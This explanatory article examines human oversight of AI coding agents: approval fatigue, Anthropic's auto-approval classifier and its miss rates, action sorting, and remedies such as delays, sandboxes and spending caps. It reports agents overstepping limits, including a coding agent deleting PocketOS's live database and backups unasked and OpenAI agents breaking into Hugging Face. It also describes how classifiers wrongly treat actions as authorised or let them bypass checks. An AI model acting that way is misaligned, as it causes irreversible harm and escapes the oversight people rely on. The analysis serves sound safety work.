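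The testers were not working on their own projects, and a developer whose own database was at risk would probably be more careful. That doesn't explain why the testers got worse during the session, a decline consistent with approval fatigue. The experiment also used obviously dangerous commands, which may be the easiest kind for a classifier to catch. Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its product works.

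In August, Anthropic began making automatic approval the default for individual and team subscribers. The classifier blocks actions it rates as too risky, and the agent usually tries another approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user for approval. In October, the company announced the same default for most of its Claude apps.

Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic also found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic approval. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own settings and may have used them for different work. The company still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

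### How many reviewers an agent needs

An agent that acts every 5 seconds carries out 720 actions an hour. If a person spends 30 seconds on each, the review takes

720 × 30 seconds = 21,600 seconds, or 6 hours.

The company would need six reviewers working without a break to approve every action of one agent. If the agent sends only 2% of its actions for approval, it makes about 14 requests an hour, and one person can review them all in about 7 minutes.

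One agent's 14 requests an hour already exceed the long-term limit of 12 alarms an hour for plant operators, and a request every four minutes makes it hard to concentrate on anything else. Eight agents, the number one person could supervise by this calculation, would send a request every 31 seconds.

The testers in the experiment did worst after 50 requests, which a user would reach in about three and a half hours at 14.4 requests an hour. Anthropic reports that people use Claude Code for an average of 20 hours a week, which would mean 288 requests a week at the same rate.

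Slow responses also reduce the agent's working time if it has to wait for each answer. If 2% of its actions need approval, the agent works for 250 seconds between requests. It spends 89% of its time working if the reviewer answers in 30 seconds, but only 43% if the reviewer takes five minutes to notice the request and then 30 seconds to answer it. This gives people a strong incentive to switch the requests off.

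### Sorting actions by reversibility and reach

If the agent picked the 2% of actions for review at random, the reviewer would see only about two of every 100 dangerous ones. A better method is to sort actions by whether anyone can undo them and by how many people or systems they affect.

Automatic approval in Anthropic's Claude Code lets the agent read and search files without a check. The agent can also edit files inside the project, since developers can review those edits and reverse them with version control. Most other actions, including commands and changes outside the project, go to a classifier.

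A company could use the same principle to decide what a person sees. In this hypothetical hour, the agent again carries out 720 actions:

| Type of action | Number | Oversight | Reviewer's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and searching | 500 | None | 0 minutes |
| Edits that version control can undo | 180 | One review of all the edits together | 5 minutes |
| Reversible changes to shared systems | 30 | Automatic check | 0 minutes |
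| Irreversible actions, such as emailing customers | 10 | A person approves each one | 10 minutes |

The reviewer now has a minute for each irreversible action, twice as long as before, and receives fewer than 12 requests an hour. If the company also required approval for the 30 changes to shared systems, the reviewer would receive 40 requests an hour, more than three times that limit.

One way sorting can go wrong is by marking too many harmless actions as dangerous, which sends the reviewer too many requests. Anthropic found that its complete classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, while its fast first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5%. If the other 710 actions in the example were all harmless, a similar check would add about three requests an hour with the complete classifier and about 60 with the first stage alone.

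If the system marks dangerous actions as harmless, nobody reviews them. Suppose that one irreversible action in 50 is a harmful mistake. At ten irreversible actions an hour, there would be eight such mistakes in a 40-hour week. The next table shows how many would take effect:

| | Reviewer catches 90% | Reviewer catches 13.6%, like the testers |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting finds every irreversible action | 0.8 | 6.9 |
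| Sorting misses one in ten | 1.5 | 7.0 |

Poor sorting almost doubles the number of harmful mistakes when the reviewer is attentive, but hardly matters when the reviewer is inattentive and approves most of the mistakes anyway. A company that improves only the sorting could therefore gain very little.

Sorting is especially difficult when an action's danger depends on what the user has permitted. When Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions that users had not authorised, it missed 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised. For example, asking an agent to tidy up a proposed code change doesn't give it permission to overwrite the project's history.

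BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a harder test, which used ambiguous tasks with permitted and forbidden targets close together. The system failed to block 81% of the actions that exceeded the agent's permission. The figure was about 70% for the types of action the classifier was meant to check, so some of the failures came from rules that let actions bypass the classifier. The account is second-hand, and the test was designed to cause mistakes, so the failure rate in ordinary use is probably much lower. But the result suggests that users can make the check more reliable by stating clearly what the agent may change.

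### PocketOS, April 2026: a deletion in nine seconds

On 24 April 2026, according to AI Incident Database's *Railway API*, a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent ran in a tool called Cursor and used Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS stored the data with Railway, a cloud provider.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), Railway explains that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. The agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem and treated the deletion as a reasonable step. It also had access to far more of the Railway account than its task required.

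| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Railway's system accepts the request and starts the deletion without a waiting period |
| 9 seconds | The deletion is complete |
| Within 10 minutes | PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, publicly alerts Railway, by his account |
| By 27 April | Railway recovers the data |

Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports the nine-second deletion and a 30-hour outage. Nobody stopped the deletion, and a stop button would have been useless once it had finished. Crane noticed the problem quickly, but by then he could only ask for help.

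The data loss turned out to be reversible, though the outage could not be undone. At first, the only backup PocketOS could find was three months old, and Railway's screens showed the newer ones as unavailable. Railway also kept separate backups for disasters. According to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026), Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane.

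The case also shows how easily someone could misclassify an action. When a person deleted a database through Railway's website, the company waited 48 hours before carrying it out, and the customer could cancel. The agent used Railway's programming interface, which deleted databases immediately, so a rule that classified deletions as reversible would have been wrong for the agent.

Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to all deletions, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway is also reassessing how it limits access. If someone again needed ten minutes to respond, they would have 288 times as long as they needed, compared with about one-seventieth in April.

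Crane wanted Railway to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. A person would then have to approve each deletion, which could prevent an outage, whereas a delayed deletion may still make the data unavailable until someone restores it. People rarely delete live databases, so the extra request would not add much to approval fatigue. A provider could reasonably use both confirmation and delayed deletion.

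### Creating time with delays, sandboxes and spending caps

*Delayed execution* gives people time to cancel an action before it becomes final. The delay must be longer than the time people take to notice a problem, which can vary greatly. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, they carried out about 17,600 actions over two and a half days. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI took at least a week from the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible. A 48-hour delay would have expired by then. It would also be too short for a company that deleted records it opens only once a month, unless someone there read a notice of the deletion.

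Abdelwahab recommends making destructive actions slow and recovery fast. Delays are unsuitable when waiting does harm. For example, an agent that repairs a hospital's booking system shouldn't wait two days to restart it. For changes that can wait, Railway also offers *staged changes*, which group several modifications and apply them only when the customer approves.

A *sandbox* is an isolated environment where an agent can work without affecting anything outside it. The online shop could give its agent a copy of the customer database. If the agent deleted the wrong accounts, the manager could discard the copy, however long it took to find the mistake. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but laborious, because people have to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. The shop's agent could test deletions in a sandbox, but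 it could not email real customers. The copy also becomes outdated, so a deletion that was correct on Monday's data might be wrong by Wednesday.

A *spending cap* limits the loss while people are still finding the problem. Suppose that an agent buys advertising and each action costs $2. At 720 actions an hour, it could spend $1,440 an hour. With an hourly cap, the largest possible loss is roughly

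hourly cap × hours until someone stops the agent.

If a manager checks every two hours, a cap of $100 an hour limits the loss to about $200 instead of $2,880. A total cap of $100 would stop the agent after 50 purchases, or about four minutes, and it would then have to wait for a person. Companies also need a cap across all their agents, since ten agents with $100 each can spend $1,000. But a spending cap would not have helped PocketOS, because deleting a database doesn't require a purchase.

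Like a trading firm's kill switch, an interrupt button can stop further actions but can't reverse completed ones. It works best alongside a measure that keeps the agent's earlier actions reversible or limits the harm they can do.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Extra time helps only if the person can recognise a mistake. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing agents erodes this ability. Like the plant operators Bainbridge described, people who let an agent do the work get less practice and lose track of what is happening. They then rely on shortcuts, approve more and examine less, so they get even less practice.

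Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on people's reactions. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training on their approvals could produce more confident, simplified summaries. Mistakes would then be harder to notice, so later users would approve even more. The paper presents this as a risk and doesn't report any measurement of the whole loop.

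The evidence it cites for the decline in people's abilities varies in how closely it relates to agents:

- Experienced developers who oversee coding agents treat the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.
- Users of AI chatbots mistake a fluent style or the presence of citations for signs of accuracy.
- In an early study, people who wrote essays with a language model showed reduced connectivity between brain regions.
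- Developers have published accounts of how tedious it is to supervise coding agents.

This is good evidence that people often oversee AI badly, but weaker evidence that overseeing agents makes them worse at it over the years. The brain study was about writing essays, and the developers' shortcuts could be a response to having too much to read. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment happened within a single session, so it may reflect tiredness that passes after a night's sleep rather than the loss of a skill that has to be relearned.

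The higher interruption rate among experienced Claude Code users doesn't refute the argument, because those users may be interrupting for convenience, and people who complete 750 sessions may have been unusually capable from the start. A better test would follow the same developers for a year and measure how many planted errors they found. Some would regularly work without AI, to see whether that practice makes a difference.

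One of three objections Mitchell and colleagues respond to is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent acts, and the user has to follow a plan that is already under way. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. These points explain why overseeing an agent is harder than using a search engine, but they don't show that people can't learn to do it.

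Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. According to the paper, this is partly right, but an explanation can be wrong or can influence users before they have formed their own view. A better interface also cannot prevent fatigue during a long session.

Others expect AI to become so well aligned with people's intentions that it no longer needs oversight. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated such alignment, and that training on users' preferences is an unreliable way to achieve it because users tend to prefer fluent and agreeable answers.

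Proposed remedies include having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the agent's, planting known errors to test their attention, having them regularly do the work without AI, and ensuring that the person who approves an action doesn't benefit from it. Some of these measures have drawbacks. For example, measuring how carefully employees review an agent's work is workplace surveillance, and managers could use the data against them.

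They also recommend letting agents do more without approval and checking some properties automatically, so that people can concentrate on decisions that need judgement. Automatic approval is compatible with this advice. Fewer requests reduce fatigue, but they also give people less practice. A developer who sees only the rarest and hardest cases may no longer know the project well enough to judge them.

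### A three-month study of oversight work

Reviewers also need a reason to stay interested. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors who oversaw an AI learning assistant for 159 statistics students. Each tutor was supposed to read at least five conversations a week and comment on the assistant's behaviour. The tutors saw the conversations afterwards, so they could influence only the assistant's future answers.

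After six weeks, the tutors described the work as repetitive and didn't know whether their comments had any effect. One called it "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". They had enough freedom and the workload was manageable, but several saw little point in the work.

In the ninth week, the researchers introduced a new interface and, for the first time, changed the assistant's instructions in response to the tutors' comments. The interface changes had mixed results:

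| New feature | Result |
|---|---|
| Filter for choosing conversations, for example by length | Tutors could concentrate on the more interesting ones |
| Page for sharing conversations with other tutors | Created a sense of community |
| Comments on the tutors' own feedback | Useful, but tutors wanted them more often |
| Messages to students | Allowed more direct corrections, but students couldn't reply |
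| Saving conversations for later | One tutor used it to collect cases to discuss with colleagues |

Most tutors felt more competent after the changes, but they still didn't know whether their comments made a difference. The assistant had changed only once, so they had little improvement to see, even with a better screen. Staff who review an agent's logs could have the same problem if nobody uses their reports.

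The study included only eight people, who used the new interface for about three weeks. It didn't measure whether they caught more mistakes, so it provides evidence of how reviewers experience the work, but only indirect evidence of how well they do it.

The tutors also disagreed about what counted as a mistake. The assistant had to give students enough help without giving away the answer, and one tutor noticed opposite problems in different conversations. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can show reviewers where they disagree, but that the teaching team, or whoever else is responsible for the system, has to decide how it should behave.
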